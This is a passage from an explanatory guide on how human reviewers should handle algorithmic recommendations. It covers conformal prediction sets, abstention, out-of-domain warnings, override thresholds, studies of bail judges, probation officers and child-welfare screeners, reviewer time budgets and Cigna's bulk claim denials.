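Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95 per cent of the time. Suppose a tool gives every possible diagnosis a score. The developer takes 99 past patients left out of training and records the score of each patient's true diagnosis. The fifth lowest of these scores, say 0.08, becomes the cut-off. For a new patient, the tool lists every diagnosis that scores at least 0.08.

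If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, her true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5 per cent chance of being among the lowest five and left off the list. This holds for any model, even one whose scores are poorly calibrated.

The guarantee holds only on average across all patients. A tool could reach 95 per cent overall by including the right diagnosis for 97 per cent of patients in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the total, but for only 77 per cent of everyone else. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) recommends variants that address subgroups, such as Mondrian conformal prediction. These need past cases from the group, so they can't help with a kind of patient the tool has never been tested on.

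The argument about ranking fails when a case is out of domain, because an unfamiliar patient's true diagnosis may tend to score lower than those of the other 99. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) tested this with photographs that a model had to sort into 1,000 categories. Some pictures were heavily blurred or covered with artificial snow or frost. The prediction sets contained the correct label for about 96 per cent of clean pictures. For damaged ones the guarantee no longer held, and coverage was roughly 80 per cent. It stayed that high because the sets grew. For difficult pictures, the typical set went from 15 labels to between 41 and 63, depending on the damage.

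A long list of possible answers signals that the system is uncertain, but it is hard to use. Zhang and colleagues had 600 people label pictures with a conformal set, with the model's top answer, with its top ten, or with no help. On clean pictures, the sets helped no more than the top answer or top ten, and sometimes less. They helped somewhat on damaged pictures, especially when the set was small. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reached the more favourable conclusion in its title after an experiment comparing two kinds of set with equal coverage. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) cautions against generalising from any single experiment, because little is known about how people use the sets. For now, a deployer could treat an unusually large set as a warning without displaying the list prominently.

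### Abstention

A system can also abstain, giving no recommendation when its uncertainty passes a limit. The deployer chooses the limit and so decides how much work goes back to people. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports a test of a model on images of the digestive tract after a shift in resolution. The model was right on 68 per cent of all cases and on 85 per cent of the quarter with the lowest uncertainty. If it had abstained on the other three-quarters, experts would have had to read them.

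Even in that quarter, the model found only 61 per cent of the abnormal cases. Most of the improvement came from recognising normal images. If a reviewer assumed that the remaining recommendations were safe because the system had set aside the hard cases, they would still miss many abnormal ones.

### What to do with 65 warnings

Suppose 20 of 1,000 cases are out of domain, and a detector catches 80 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It flags 16 of the 20 and 49 of the 980 ordinary cases, so the reviewer gets 65 warnings, only about a quarter of which are right. Of the 935 cases without a warning, 4 are out of domain.

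It is sensible to treat a warning as a signal to go through the five checks in the table. Cancelling the recommendation after every warning would discard 49 recommendations whose measured accuracy still applied, but a reviewer who learns that three in four warnings are false may start dismissing them all. If the five checks together take five minutes per case and a full assessment takes thirty, checking all 65 cases and fully assessing only the 16 that were correctly flagged takes about thirteen and a half hours, compared with more than thirty-two hours for fully assessing all 65.

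A warning that a case falls outside what the system was built for should include the reason. If the warning reads "income far above any in the training data", the reviewer knows to check the payslip, whereas "unusual case" would leave her searching the whole file. She should record what she finds so that the deployer can measure how many warnings are right and adjust the detector.

The deployer should also track the total number of warnings. If out-of-domain cases rose from 20 to 100 in 1,000, the same detector would give 125 warnings, 80 of them correct. Such a rise probably means that a form, a data supplier or the population has changed, and the deployer should check for this before reviewers work through the warnings one by one.

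### Whether people notice

Liu and her co-authors ran the best-known early test of how people and AI perform together on cases unlike the AI's training data. The three tasks were to predict whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and what someone's profession was from a short biography. They trained simple models only on older defendants (aged 25 or 26 and over) and on biographies of at least 281 characters. Then they hired 1,296 people online for each task. Each person judged ten cases like the training data and ten from the group left out. Some had no help, while others saw the model's predictions or had practised with its explanations.

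| Accuracy, per cent | Model, in domain | Model, out of domain | People alone, in domain | People alone, out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the terms of release | 68.4 | 55.0 | 60.9 | 55.9 |
| Reoffending | 65.5 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 54.5 |
| Profession | 84.1 | 76.6 | 63.5 | 68.4 |

Guessing would have scored 50 per cent on the first two tasks, so the models predicted poorly for young defendants. On cases similar to the training data, people with the model's help did worse than the model alone in every task. On cases unlike the training data, the gap narrowed, but people never did significantly better than the model, partly because young defendants were harder for people to judge too.

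In the release task, people agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often out of domain, but the answers of people who never saw a prediction also matched those wrong predictions less often. The drop therefore doesn't show that people noticed a problem with the model. No group was warned that a case was of a new kind. The study used simple models and untrained participants and is now mainly of historical interest, but it gives no reason to expect reviewers to spot such cases unaided.

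*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), a reanalysis of five public studies with 1,074 participants in all, suggests that people are slow to adjust when an AI becomes less reliable. When researchers deliberately lowered the quality of the AI's help, people's performance dropped sharply and then only partly recovered. If a change in the law suddenly makes a system unreliable, this delay will harm the first people affected.

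Abstention might avoid the problem by withholding bad advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 American clinicians. Each read descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and decided whether to treat them for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. For some patients, an AI model gave a score for each disease. One group of clinicians saw all the scores, including wrong ones. For the other group, the researchers replaced the wrong scores, and a few right ones, with a message that the model "defers to you".

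On the decisions where the model was wrong or hidden, clinicians were right 62 per cent of the time without AI, 50 per cent with the wrong score and 55 per cent with the message. The gap between 62 and 55 could be due to chance. But clinicians failed to give 42 per cent of needed treatments with the message, up from 31 per cent without AI. Some may have taken the missing score as a sign that the disease was absent, although all had confirmed beforehand that it was not. The share of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools at work and by 2 among those who had, but the study was too small to establish that difference.

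The hidden predictions were wrong, but the cases were not necessarily outside what the system was built for. The researchers also knew the true diagnoses when they chose what to hide. A real system would not, so it would choose less well. A deployer could replace the message with "not assessed: decide from the file" and require an explicit answer for each disease, then test whether reviewers leave out fewer treatments.

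A system's abstentions also affect how people treat the advice it does give. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 455 people made eight financial decisions. For one group, the AI abstained on two of them. Among self-rated financial experts, acceptance of its later advice was 53 per cent in that group, against 38 per cent in the group that always got advice. Among the other participants it was slightly lower with abstention, 68 against 73 per cent, a difference that could be chance. The researchers chose the abstentions at random but told participants that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, so the experts' greater acceptance didn't depend on the AI abstaining in the right cases. The advice in this experiment was always sound, but a system that abstains on the wrong cases might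 gain the same trust.

In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that software had drawn on spinal scans. With an uncertainty display, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Faster and more trusting review is an improvement only if physicians still catch the bad outlines, so a deployer should test a display by counting the errors that reviewers catch.

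### After recognising an out-of-domain case

Once the reviewer knows that a case is out of domain, she loses the usual reason to trust the recommendation, but it may still be right. For example, on 107 examinations of children with brittle bones, the fracture tool was right 74.8 per cent of the time, while seven radiologists working alone averaged 83.4 per cent. When the radiologists reread the images with the tool's output at least eight weeks later, they averaged 90.7 per cent. Some of the gain may have come from the second reading, since no group reread the images without the tool. Still, when they changed their minds about an image to agree with the tool, they were right 83 per cent of the time. Most of the benefit came from reporting fewer fractures that weren't there, but they also missed slightly more of the real ones.

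Rejecting the recommendation automatically would therefore be another way of letting the system decide. If the evidence in the file is good and the reviewer knows this kind of case, she should decide afresh, preferably before looking at the recommendation again. She can then use it to prompt a second look at the case. If she ignores it altogether, she loses its help when it is right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, some people worked through parts of difficult questions without seeing the model's answers. They showed less sign of over-reliance, but where the model was right, they scored 25 percentage points lower than people who had seen its top two answers.

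If the case is outside the reviewer's experience as well as the system's domain, she should pass it to someone who has handled similar cases. A general radiologist, for example, may be no more reliable than the software on brittle bones. If the problem is a bad input, she can correct it and run the system again, which may bring the case back within what the system was built for. A change in the law or a misuse of the output affects other people's cases too, so she should report it to whoever can suspend the system.

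In the fisherwoman's case, the reviewer needs the boat's record of her pay for each trip, and perhaps a colleague who knows how the rules treat irregular earnings. If the next payment is due before the papers arrive, continuing the benefit is probably safer. The office can recover an overpayment later, but stopping the benefit may leave her unable to pay her rent.

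## What evidence justifies an override?

A reviewer can use the same comparison of harms that favours continuing the fisherwoman's benefit to determine how sure she must be that a recommendation is wrong before she overrides it.

### The override threshold

Take a decision with two options, such as paying or stopping a benefit. Let p be the probability that the recommendation is wrong, given everything the reviewer knows. Let C_a be the cost of accepting a wrong recommendation and C_o the cost of a mistaken override, each compared with making the right decision. Accepting has an expected cost of p × C_a, because it does harm only if the recommendation is wrong. Overriding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_o, because it does harm only if the recommendation is right. Overriding is therefore better when

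p × C_a > (1 − p) × C_o

which rearranges to

p > C_o / (C_o + C_a).

The right-hand side is the override threshold. It is 50 per cent if the two costs are equal, and 25 per cent if accepting an error costs three times as much as a mistaken override.

Suppose 5 per cent of a system's recommendations are wrong. The reviewer notices a sign that is present in 60 per cent of wrong recommendations and 4 per cent of correct ones. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 50 are wrong, and 30 of those show the sign. Of the 950 correct ones, 38 also show it. So 30 of the 68 recommendations with the sign are wrong, or about 44 per cent.

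If wrongly accepting a recommendation is as harmful as wrongly overriding one, she should accept it, even though the sign makes an error almost nine times as likely as usual. Overriding all 68 recommendations would correct 30 decisions and spoil 38. If wrongly accepting is three times as harmful, she should override, because the 44 per cent chance of error is well above the 25 per cent threshold. The 38 mistaken overrides would then do 38 units of harm, but the other 30 would prevent 90.

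The answer also depends on how often the system is wrong where it is used. If 10 per cent of recommendations were wrong instead of 5, the same sign would mean a 62.5 per cent chance of error, and she should override even if wrongly overriding and wrongly accepting were equally harmful.

No reviewer can do this for every file. The deployer can calculate how often the recommendation was wrong in past cases with the sign and print that percentage next to the threshold, so that the reviewer only has to compare the two. It should print separate thresholds for recommendations to stop a benefit and recommendations to pay it. If wrongly stopping a benefit is three times as bad as wrongly paying it, the reviewer should override a recommendation to stop once the chance of error passes 25 per cent, but a recommendation to pay only once it passes 75 per cent.

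The reviewer can often avoid the choice by finding out more. If the recommendation has a 44 per cent chance of being wrong, and wrongly accepting it is as bad as wrongly overriding it, accepting carries an expected loss of 0.44 of an error. A phone call that would settle the matter is worth making if it is less of a burden than that. The threshold for overriding applies when she has to decide with the information she already has.

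A sound recommendation based on a forecast can turn out "wrong" more often than not. Suppose a tool recommends detaining defendants who have a 30 per cent chance of committing a crime before trial. Seven in ten of them would not commit one if released. If the law treats releasing someone who offends as four times as bad as detaining someone who would not, the chance of error must exceed 80 per cent to justify an override, so 70 per cent is not enough. A judge who thought the two mistakes equally bad would override every one of these recommendations without any new evidence, because she disagreed with how the law weighs the mistakes.

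The formula covers harm to the people affected and to the public, but a decision can also harm the reviewer. A judge may read in the newspaper about a man she released, but will probably never hear about one who lost his job in jail. A recommendation can change her decision by giving her something to cite in her defence. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation and found that recommending leniency increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30 to 40 per cent. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the judges' decisions changed even where the predictions of risk had not. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in defendants'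 misconduct. If the deployer sets the threshold in advance, reviewers at least have a standard that doesn't change as an election approaches.

### Information the system has already used

A relevant and worrying fact may be no reason to override if the system has already taken it into account. Suppose people with a drug problem reoffend twice as often as others, and a tool that takes a man's drug problem into account estimates his risk of reoffending at 20 per cent. A probation officer who reads about the drug problem in his file and doubles the figure to 40 has counted it twice, because 20 per cent was already the estimate for someone with his record and his drug problem.

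Reviewers often seem to override a tool because of factors it already scores. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, examined 259,571 people under the supervision of US federal probation officers, who score each person on 15 items to predict rearrest. Officers may then override the tool and choose a different level of supervision. The tool already scores substance abuse, the reason officers gave most often for discretionary overrides (25 per cent of explanations), and criminal history (about 10 per cent).

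A system can use a fact and still give it the wrong weight, especially if it only adds up points. A reviewer can't see that from one file, but an analyst can check many files for it. If the system errs more often on people whose files contain that fact than on others with the same score, the fact belongs on the list of failure conditions.

Reviewers can also count their own evidence twice. A missing payslip and a missing letter from the employer look like two signs of an error, but if the employer has gone out of business, both have the same cause and the second adds almost nothing.

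### Ranking the evidence

| Evidence | Example | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong input | The system used a salary of 400,000, and the payslip says 40,000 | Correct it and run the system again; if that is impossible, decide from the file |
| A relevant fact the system lacked | A hospital letter explains the absences that lowered a worker's score | Override if the fact would change the outcome for most people in the same position |
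| A matching failure condition | Two employers have the same tax number, and 48 of 60 such flags were wrong | Take the measured error rate as the probability and compare it with the threshold |
| Contrary expert judgment on the same facts | A radiologist sees no fracture where the software marks one | Override if experts have proved more accurate than the system on such cases; otherwise get a second opinion |
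| Unease without a stated reason | "Something about this claim is odd" | Spend a few minutes looking for a checkable fact; if there is none, accept |

A wrong input is the best evidence for an override because anyone can verify it and it undermines the calculation itself. It doesn't prove the result wrong, though, since an error such as a misspelt street name may have changed nothing. A fact the system lacked is nearly as good if it is documented and its effect is clear. A failure condition shows only how often similar recommendations were wrong, but one with an 80 per cent error rate can be stronger evidence than a missing fact of doubtful relevance.

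Expert disagreement is harder to weigh as evidence. The radiologists who examined children with brittle bones were more accurate than the software even when they worked alone, so their disagreement was strong evidence. Disagreement is much weaker evidence when it comes from a caseworker who looks at the same list of past arrests as a risk tool and makes a different forecast. Cohen and colleagues cite more than 60 years of research in which unstructured professional judgment consistently predicted less well than statistical tools.

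Unease is the weakest evidence for an override, but it may be the first sign of a real problem. An experienced reviewer may notice that a signature doesn't match before she can say what bothers her. If she looks again and finds the mismatch, she has a fact to support an override. If she finds nothing, the recommendation's ordinary error rate is still her best estimate of the chance that it is wrong.

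### Meehl's broken leg

In Paul Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has a broken leg. This is the model for every override based on a fact the system lacked. The example is persuasive because the broken leg is unusually good evidence. Anyone can verify the plaster cast, and the injury would keep almost anybody at home. Broken legs are also so rare among cinema-goers that the formula's designer had no reason to include them.

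Most exceptions in practice are weaker. Suppose the man has instead had a tiring week. The formula lacked that fact too, but many tired people go to the cinema, some because they are tired. A caseworker who learns that a claimant "comes from a good family" has similarly weak grounds for an override.

A numerical example illustrates Meehl's warning that people find too many broken legs. Suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 recommendations wrong, and ten of those errors involve a fact as decisive as a broken leg. A reviewer spots and corrects all ten. She also overrides 60 other recommendations because of facts that seemed just as telling but had no bearing on the outcome. At the usual error rate, six of those 60 were wrong anyway, so she corrects six and turns 54 correct recommendations into wrong decisions. She will probably remember the ten exceptions she caught, but the total number of wrong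 decisions has risen from 100 to 138.

The reviewer can test a fact by imagining 20 people with the same fact in their files and asking how many would turn out differently from what the system predicts. For the broken leg, nearly all would. If she can't say how many, she should treat the fact as a reason to look further.

### Bail judges

The best evidence on whether reviewers find real exceptions comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. In 37,855 cases, a tool used the defendant's age, record and current charges to recommend release or detention before trial. Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations for release and 54 per cent of those for detention, or 18 per cent overall. By law, they could consider only the risk that the defendant would fail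 to appear in court or be arrested for a new crime.

A judge who overrides the tool because she wants to release more people will tend to see more misconduct, so the amount of misconduct alone doesn't measure how well she predicts it. The researchers therefore compared each judge's results with those the tool would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores.

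For that, the researchers needed to know how detained defendants would have behaved, which is the selective labels problem again. Judges worked in shifts, so defendants were assigned to them almost at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and their cases showed roughly how often all defendants below that score would commit misconduct if released. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers estimated that rate by extending the trend across judges.

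On this comparison, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the tool and 10 per cent did better. About 69 per cent of the judges did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random, although the margin of error is wide (roughly 41 to 97 per cent). On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. Angelova and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2025 with the same main result.

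These judges had little chance to learn anything new. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted under five minutes, and they seldom asked the defendant a question. The result may not carry over to a caseworker who interviews people for an hour, though that caseworker can also hear many details that seem to justify an override but don't.

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants with similar scores and records. Years of experience made no clear difference, but judges who had been police officers were less likely to be among the better ones.

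Angelova and colleagues modeled the habits of each group of judges, using only facts that the tool already had. Both models did slightly worse than the tool, so reweighing those facts seems to have done a little harm. For instance, both groups were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release people on probation or parole than other defendants with the same score, although the tool already counts that status. The better judges did better than the model of their habits, apparently because they also used facts that the tool lacked. The other judges did worse than their model, apparently because such facts led them to worse decisions.

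The weaker judges were more reluctant than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither factor predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing to release people when court staff had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to others, which did predict misconduct. After someone unconnected with their current cases was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate did not change significantly. In a survey, the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race, and the better judges to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

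The researchers call this part of their evidence suggestive, and their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to reliably identify the good ones. Still, the pattern fits Meehl's warning. Both groups found exceptions, but only the better judges chose facts relevant to what the defendant would do.

### Hiring managers and child-welfare screeners

Managers who hire staff usually meet the applicants, so they have a better chance than the bail judges of learning something that isn't in the system's data. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. An early version of the paper reports that the test was introduced at different times in 131 locations and improved the match between workers and jobs, measured by how long workers stayed, by about 15 per cent. Given similar applicants, managers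 who more often hired against the test's recommendations made worse hires on average.

This compares managers with each other, so it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake, and length of stay is only one measure of a good hire. But a manager who believes she can spot talent the test missed should know that the managers who most often acted on that belief had the worst results.

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better, at least against one kind of error. A tool there scores hotline calls from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will later be removed from home or be the subject of another call. A call worker then decides whether to send an investigator. If the removal score is 18 or more, the screen shows "mandatory", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that a technical fault had miscalculated some inputs,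 often by entering zeros, so workers had seen wrong scores.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to test whether workers noticed wrong scores. Workers sent an investigator in 66 per cent of all calls marked mandatory, but in 57 per cent of those marked mandatory by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Of the calls shown with a score between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator in almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and in around 30 per cent of the others. Among the families they visited, investigators offered services to more than half of those whose scores should have been higher and to 15 per cent of the others.

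The workers caught some errors, but they still investigated most of the calls wrongly marked mandatory. That isn't necessarily a failure, because the score is only one factor in the decision, and what the caller said may have justified a visit. For the same reason, the correctly calculated score is an imperfect standard for judging the workers' decisions.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why the workers coped. The workers could still open the original records, which showed a family's true history when the tool was wrongly given zeros. They had also learned to decide without a score before the tool arrived, so newer staff might do less well. The workers' advantage over the tool was that they could see an input was wrong, which is the kind of evidence at the top of the table's ranking. The bail judges had to forecast behaviour from much the same facts as the tool. The two studies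 also measured different things, so they don't contradict each other. The study of the workers measured agreement with a correct score, while the bail study measured actual misconduct by defendants.

### Probation and parole

In the federal study by Cohen and colleagues, officers overrode the supervision level of 10.6 per cent of people, nearly always upwards. Among these people, the tool's original levels predicted a new arrest within two years with an AUROC of 0.67, while the officers' adjusted levels had an AUROC of 0.56, not far above chance. For example, officers used their discretion to move thousands of people up to the second-lowest level. Of those, 7.6 per cent had a new arrest, about the same as the 7.4 per cent among people the tool had originally put in the lowest level.

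Canadian studies have similar findings. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (2021) covers 40,539 people in Ontario. Overrides occurred in 15.4 per cent of cases and raised the risk level in 94 per cent of those. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original levels. But in research on 11,008 young people in Ohio, which Cohen and colleagues review, prediction got only slightly worse after overrides, and the difference was not statistically significant.

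All these figures are hard to interpret because closer supervision may itself prevent some crimes, which would make a justified override look like a bad prediction. Cohen and colleagues respond that the overall arrest rate among people with overrides was 15 per cent whether they grouped them by the old levels or the new, but the rate had to be the same because both groupings contain the same people.

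In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) tried to measure the effect of the override itself. They studied people released on parole in Georgia from 2013 to 2015, focusing on 8,352 whose scores lay near a boundary between two supervision levels. Officers chose stricter supervision than the tool recommended for 1,254 of them and more lenient supervision for 941. Using differences between officers, the researchers estimated that stricter overrides reduced reoffending, while lenient ones had no significant effect. In their view, officers could therefore save resources by being lenient in such cases.

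This is a working paper, one of its authors works for the Georgia agency that supervises parolees, and the method assumes that parolees were assigned to officers at random. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that the officers picked the right people. Stricter supervision might have done as much good for 1,254 people chosen at random. An override can therefore have no predictive value and still help. A deployer should decide in advance whether it wants overrides to predict better or to produce better results, because each goal requires different evidence.

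### Overrides on grounds of law, fairness or mercy

A judge may agree that a burglar is likely to reoffend and still spare him prison because he is the only carer for his dying mother. She isn't disputing the score, so a later arrest wouldn't show that she was wrong. Angelova and colleagues point out that bail judges in the city they studied had a single legal aim, so researchers could test their decisions for accuracy. A sentencing judge may pursue several aims, and a risk tool often covers only some of them.

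A legal override is justified when following the recommendation would be unlawful, even if its prediction were right. For example, a lender's software might recommend refusing a woman a loan because her earnings fell during maternity leave, in a country that forbids lenders to consider such a drop. The reviewer can justify the override by citing the rule, regardless of how likely she is to repay.

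An override for fairness often concerns how the case was handled. If an office stops a man's benefit because he didn't answer a letter, but it sent the letter to his old address, he should get another chance to answer, whether or not he was entitled to the money. The reviewer should be ready to do the same for everyone whose letter didn't reach them.

Overrides based on mercy are the hardest to check, because they respond to one person's hardship. A deployer can ask whether the reviewer has the authority to grant mercy and whether she grants it to people of every background in similar trouble. Hardship can also matter when she overrides a recommendation because of a factual error. If a family would lose its home, accepting a wrong recommendation does more harm than usual, so the reviewer needs less evidence of an error, but she still needs some.

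Reviewers should record these grounds separately from factual ones. Otherwise a hunch about a likeable applicant can be mistaken for mercy, and an act of mercy can be counted against the reviewer as a bad forecast. An appeal to values also doesn't excuse every inaccurate reviewer. Angelova and colleagues found that bail judges who beat the tool on accuracy were also more likely to beat it on racial fairness, which suggests that the less accurate judges weren't generally giving up accuracy to treat racial groups more equally.

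A system can also contain value judgments, and reviewers may not resist them. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes a tool for US immigration detention that stopped recommending release in June 2017. Officers' formal discretion did little to offset the change. Recommendations to detain became much more common, but officers overrode them only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who wanted to release someone.

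### Whether to restrict overrides

Most of the field evidence favours restricting overrides. Cohen and colleagues ask why agencies that have adopted a tested risk tool should allow professional overrides at all. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automating release decisions in one city, at the judges' existing release rates, would have prevented about 300 pretrial offences a year. Restricting overrides also makes it more likely that two people with the same facts get the same answer, whoever is on duty. MHS, which publishes risk assessments, reports in *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments* that clinical discretion weakens their validity. MHS has a commercial interest in that view, but the independent studies support it.

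Defenders of discretion argue from the individual case. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in the 1940s that even if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. Taken literally, this would rule out most medical prognosis, but the 80 per cent is a starting point, and better information about the boy should change it. Some professionals do have such information. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they knew more. Systems also break, as Allegheny County's did, and someone with access to the records has to be allowed to act on them. Even a more accurate risk score would not take account of the burglar's mother.

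The two sides mostly have different kinds of override in mind. The studies of bail, hiring and probation give strong reason not to let reviewers replace a forecast with their own reading of the same facts. They give little reason to stop a reviewer from correcting a wrong salary, and no reason to stop one from refusing to carry out an unlawful recommendation. A deployer can therefore reasonably require reviewers to cite a documented fact when they override a recommendation on factual grounds.

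Limiting overrides to a fixed list of permitted grounds is common but calls for caution. In the federal probation system, the worst overrides were those that policy allowed for a whole category of people. Officers moved almost everyone with a sex-offence override to the highest risk level, and the AUROC for that group fell from 0.66 to 0.51. For people overridden at an officer's own discretion, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.63. A listed ground needs the same testing as a condition under which the tool is thought to fail.

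Federal officers had to justify each discretionary override in detail and get a supervisor's approval, but their overrides still made predictions less accurate. A written reason is useful if somebody checks that it refers to new information. A supervisor who shares the officer's beliefs about drugs and crime will not notice that the officer is counting information the tool has already used. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single override policy suits every workplace, because the result depends on how good the reviewers are. Once a deployer has enough cases to judge, it could give more freedom to reviewers whose overrides have proved correct.

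### A record for accepting and overriding

Reviewers need a form short enough to fill in on a busy day, and its questions about the evidence should expose weak grounds. In the invented entry below, a benefits office wants to stop payments to a woman who earned 1,800 in May and apparently 4,000 in June.

| Field | When to fill it in | Completed entry |
|---|---|---|
| Case, date and system version | Always (the software can do it) | Claim 2207, 14 July, version 3.1 |
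| Recommendation | Always (the software can do it) | Stop the benefit: June income of 4,000 exceeds the limit of 2,500 |
| Decision | Always | Override; benefit continues |
| Main fact, and where to find it | Always | June payslip, document 6: 2,000 of the 4,000 is back pay for January to May |
| Did the system already have this fact? | Always | No, it receives only monthly totals |
| Ground | Overrides | A relevant fact the system lacked |
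| Why this changes the result | Overrides | Spread over the months she earned it, her income never exceeds 2,200 |
| Chance of error, and threshold | Factual overrides | Over 90 per cent; threshold 25 per cent |
| Rule or principle, and authority to apply it | Overrides on grounds of law, fairness or mercy | Not applicable |

If the payslip had shown 4,000 in ordinary wages, the reviewer would have accepted the recommendation and filled in only the first five rows, with the payslip as her main fact.

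If the answer in the fifth row is "yes", she can still override, but she needs a measured failure condition, a legal ground or some other reason besides the fact itself. She can estimate the chance of error by choosing from a few bands, such as under 25 per cent, 25 to 50, 50 to 90 and over 90, since anything finer would be guesswork. If she wants to override but can't name a fact or a rule, the software should let her save the case and request a document or a colleague's opinion before she decides.

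## Does the reviewer have enough time and training?

To override the recommendation in that record, the reviewer had to open the file, find the June payslip, work out how much of it was back pay and write down her reason. If that takes 12 minutes and her employer allows her four, she will rarely do it, and most of the errors she could have caught will go uncorrected.

Suppose the benefits office's software makes 400 recommendations a day, and four reviewers each have six hours for them after meetings and letters. Together they have 1,440 minutes, or 3.6 minutes per recommendation. If a proper review takes 12 minutes, they can do 120 a day. Reviewing all 400 would take 80 hours, so the office would need 14 reviewers.

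| Choice | In this office | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hire more reviewers | Ten more, plus cover for holidays and illness | Ten salaries, and a delay while the new people learn the job |
| Produce fewer recommendations | Raise the score at which the software flags a claim, until it flags 120 a day | The software misses more real overpayments |
| Select by risk | Review the 120 cases in which an error is most likely or would do most harm | 280 decisions a day take effect without a reviewer |
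| Stop claiming that a person reviews every case | Tell claimants that software decides some cases, and offer a review on request | The rules on automated decisions apply, and may forbid some of these decisions |

An office that selects cases by risk also has to stop claiming that it reviews everything, but it may still catch more errors. Suppose 40 of the 400 recommendations are wrong. If reviewers spend 3.6 minutes on each recommendation and catch a fifth of the errors, they correct 8. If they use the list of failure conditions to pick 120 cases that contain 24 of the errors, and catch 80 per cent of those at 12 minutes per case, they correct about 19. They should keep some of the 120 places for cases picked at random, or they won't learn what goes wrong in the rest.

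The office could also let favourable recommendations take effect at once and review only those that would stop or cut a benefit. If there are 110 of these a day, four people can manage. Nobody would then notice benefits paid by mistake, so the office would have to check a sample of the favourable recommendations from time to time.

Keeping four reviewers, 400 cases and the claim that a person reviews each one costs nothing until somebody does the division.

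### Measuring how long a review takes

Timing competent people on a random sample of closed cases is a better way to estimate how long a review should take than using the current log, as managers tend to do. The log records how long reviewers spend now, which may be too little. The people being timed decide from the file, with the recommendation hidden. Their time should include looking up doubtful facts and writing the reason, but not waiting for documents to arrive. Someone then compares their decisions with the known outcomes, because a fast time isn't useful if the person got half the cases wrong.

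Timing 50 cases gives only a rough estimate. If the average is 12 minutes and the times typically vary by about 10 minutes, the true average could be anywhere from about 9 to 15 minutes. The office with 400 cases could therefore need anywhere from 10 to 17 reviewers. Timing 200 cases halves the uncertainty.

A reviewer who sees the recommendation and its reasons may need less time than someone starting from nothing. The office can test this by giving reviewers cases that include some wrong recommendations and allowing 4, 8, 12 or 16 minutes per case. If reviewers catch 35, 60, 78 and 80 per cent of the errors respectively, 4 minutes is clearly too short and going beyond 12 adds little.

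The average also doesn't show how much cases vary. An average of 12 minutes could mean that a quarter of cases take 30 minutes and the rest take 6. A reviewer with a quota of 30 cases would normally get seven or eight of the 30-minute cases and finish in six hours. On a day with 12 of them, she would need nearly eight hours. The limit should therefore be in hours, and she should be able to leave unfinished cases for the next day without being penalized.

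After that, the office can use the log to show that a reviewer didn't read a file, but not that she did. If a file takes four minutes to read and she approved the recommendation after 20 seconds, she didn't read it. If she approved it after ten minutes, she may have read it or been doing something else.

### Cigna's bulk denials

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the American health insurer Cigna turned down small claims. Its PxDx system compared each claim with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Claims that didn't match went to a company doctor for refusal. Former employees said the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patient's file. According to internal documents, they refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

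At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. At 12 minutes each, they would take 60,000 hours, which is two months' work for about 250 people. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in the two months.

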